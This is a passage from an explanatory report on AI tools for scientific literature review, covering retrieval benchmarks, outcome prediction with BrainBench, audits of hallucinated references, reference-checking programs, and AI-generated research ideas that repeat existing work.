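Missing full texts are a problem in other fields too. RAND's *A Knowledge Deluge Threatens Disaster Research* (2026) describes a review in which automatic tools could download only 49% of 1,370 publications. In an earlier project, however, the same researchers used machine learning to narrow more than 1.4 million search results to 141,857 relevant ones, which they could not have done by hand.

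### Developers' figures and independent tests

The best-known academic successor to PaperQA2 is OpenScholar, from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington. Its developers posted a preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), and announced the journal version in Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, then evaluates and revises it. According to Nature Asia (2026), judges found its answers more helpful than human experts' answers about 50% to 70% of the time. The 16 judges had doctoral-level expertise, according to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*.

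Nature Asia's Japanese press release, *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026), reports that OpenScholar was 6.1% more accurate than GPT-4o and 5.5% more accurate than PaperQA2. OpenScholar's developers designed the test that produced these figures, and PaperQA2's developers had likewise designed the test on which it beat its rivals. The free version of PaperQA2 lacks some parts of the full system, including the ability to follow citations, so outsiders who use it are testing a weaker program. OpenScholar's developers say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

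An independent test, *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. The researchers gave seven commercial research agents the topics of 72 widely cited surveys about language models and checked how many of the 3,815 papers cited in the surveys the agents found. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 20.9%, and ByteDance's Doubao did worst, with 3.2%. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, including more irrelevant ones. If an analysis depended on two of the papers, o3 would find both only about 4% of the time, assuming its chances of finding each were independent.

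In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent even found the survey itself, whose reference list contained the answers.

A recall of 21% is better than it seems, because the people who wrote the surveys also chose which papers to cite. Lin and colleagues found that before 2022, two surveys of similar topics shared less than 40% of their references on average, so a human expert writing a new survey would probably also have low recall. But four of the seven agents found less than 7% of the papers, and different choices are unlikely to explain a result that low.

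Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, show how the selection of papers can affect a review's conclusions. They had one language model write two reviews of research on food systems, using the same prompt and the same collection of 280 papers. The model chose the papers for one review and the researchers chose them for the other, and the two selections overlapped by only 20%. Nobody had asked for a particular political slant, but the model's selection led to a mainstream, politically neutral review, while the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, led to a review critical of those in power.

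The researchers tried only one topic and judged the results themselves. Still, both reviews looked competent at first, and the researchers could see what was missing only because they knew the field. They point out that AI was supposed to save them the work of reading the literature, but using it well for a review requires the expertise that comes from that reading.

### Predicting results with BrainBench

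A language model trained on much of a field's literature may also be able to predict what new studies will find. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this with BrainBench, a collection of abstracts from recent neuroscience papers. Each abstract came in two versions, the original and one in which the result had been changed but still made sense, for example by replacing an increase in brain activity with a decrease. Language models picked the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing.

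Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models for an opinion. They calculated how surprising each version was to the model, using a measure called *perplexity*:

exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave each successive word, or piece of a word, in the text. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had simply memorized the abstracts.

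A good score on this test shows that a model has learned patterns in published results, not that the results are true. Until 2016, a model trained on psychology papers would have predicted that the next published study of ego depletion would find the effect, and it would usually have been right. It would then have been wrong about the replication by 23 laboratories. A risk analyst who wants to know whether a finding will hold up needs a test that uses replications.

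Choosing between two given results is also much easier than deciding what to study. King similarly points out that people usually supply predictive AI with the problem, the data and the measure of success. Such predictions could still help researchers avoid repetition. If a model is very confident of a result before anyone has run the experiment, earlier papers may already contain the answer, so it would be worth checking them first.

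### Fabricated references

How often language models invent references depends on the model and the task. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. UW-Madison Data Science reports a rate of 78–90% for GPT-4o without a search tool. OpenScholar avoids the problem by taking its references from a database of real papers.

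Far fewer invented references end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references can't be matched to any database because of misprints or gaps in coverage, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. They estimate that papers across the four contained 146,932 invented references in all of 2025.

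A second large audit, published in *The Lancet* and summarized in Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. In PubMed Central, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Affected papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, so the 2025 figure comes to about one fabricated reference for every 320 papers. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues comes to about one for every seven papers in the same collection, more than 40 times as many.

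Much of this gap probably comes from the methods. The *Lancet* audit could check only references with an identifying number, and counted one as fabricated only if the number led to a different work and the title appeared in no major database. Zhao and colleagues could also count invented references without a number, but they attribute the whole rise in unmatched titles to language models, and some of it may have other causes, such as real papers that the databases don't yet contain. The *Lancet* figure is therefore probably too low, and Zhao and colleagues' figure may be too high, though both audits found a steep rise.

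Smaller counts also show an increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At the largest conference it covered, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, so Zhao and colleagues, who compared only titles, would have missed it.

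Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so a reader can't identify these papers by their general quality. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references to their journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review. arXiv can apply its penalty for unchecked AI output only when somebody notices the problem.

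Programs that check references are not yet accurate enough to replace a person. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had other serious faults.

| Program | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

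A third of the references in this small test were faulty, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate that 39 in every 10,000 references on arXiv are invented. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms in the test. If it performed equally well on 10,000 arXiv references, it would catch 21 of the 39 invented ones and wrongly flag about 2,800 others. Authors can use such programs more easily than archives can, because someone who has read the cited papers can dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

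Invented references also credit people who are already well known. When the named authors exist, they have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues found a similar though less certain tendency among the real references in the same papers. If language models steer readers toward prominent authors, a little-known paper that contradicts the prevailing view becomes even easier to miss.

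### Research ideas that already exist

Some researchers now also ask language models for ideas. For a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers, and those who served as reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human experts. But reviewers can rate an idea as novel simply because they haven't seen it before.

In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals, as if checking for plagiarism. The experts found that 24% of the proposals paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one. The source papers' authors helped confirm these cases. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 38%. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at finding the copied ideas, which the models had expressed in new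 words.

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem they call the "101st-paper trap", in which the idea that naturally comes next after reading the first 100 papers in a field may already be in the 101st. To avoid this, their program Agon, which carries out research projects with little human help, reads 400 to 2,000 papers on each topic. Someone reading eight papers a day would need 50 to 250 days to read that many.

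One of Agon's agents chooses search terms and papers. Other agents each read one paper, write a summary for a shared wiki, report any overlap with the proposed idea, and suggest new search terms. Agon then searches again. It stops working on an idea after enough revisions if the latest round of reading hasn't changed its assessment of the idea's novelty or feasibility. As with the AI Risk Repository's stopping rule, a round that finds nothing is by itself weak evidence that no relevant papers were missed, because every search may have used the wrong terms.

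The evidence for Agon comes from its developers, who report thousands of rounds of automated work in more than ten fields. This shows that the program can keep running, but not that its ideas are new. The developers also list 22 kinds of failure, including "literature avoidance", which they say takes a scientist's judgment to detect. The list gives the severity of each failure but not how often it occurs. Independent researchers could repeat Gupta and Pruthi's exercise with Agon's proposals to see whether experts find earlier sources for fewer than 24% of them.

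### More checking and more output

Programs that find earlier work should reduce repetition, but AI also helps people write more papers. Suppose researchers start *N* projects, a share *p* of which would repeat a prior result, and they find that result in time in a share *r* of those cases. The number of repeated projects is then

*N* × *p* × (1 − *r*)

If better search raises *r* from 50% to 75%, half as many projects repeat earlier work. If the number of projects also doubles, the number of repeats stays the same. Submissions to arXiv doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, although AI tools are not the only reason and submissions are not the same as projects. *p* may also rise, because there are more earlier papers to repeat and people who ask the same model for ideas may get similar ones.

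Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that careless users of AI are among those writing more. They compared authors whose papers contained invented references with other authors who published in the same field at the same time. The first group had published much less before 2023. By 2025 its output had grown 1.9 times as much as the other group's on arXiv, and 3.1 times as much on SSRN. Many of these authors were early in their careers, so part of this growth would probably have happened anyway. But people who don't check whether their references exist are unlikely to have checked whether their result is already in the literature.

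These tools can find forgotten work, such as published solutions to Erdős problems, but the benefit depends on whether people search before they start and read the results.

The evaluations of these programs measure answers, citations and retrieved papers, but not how often projects repeat earlier work. A trial could measure this directly by randomly assigning researchers who are planning a study to use either such a program or their usual methods. Specialists who didn't know which the researchers had used would later search for prior results the researchers had missed. If 24% of projects repeated earlier work without the program and 12% did with it, a trial with about 160 projects in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
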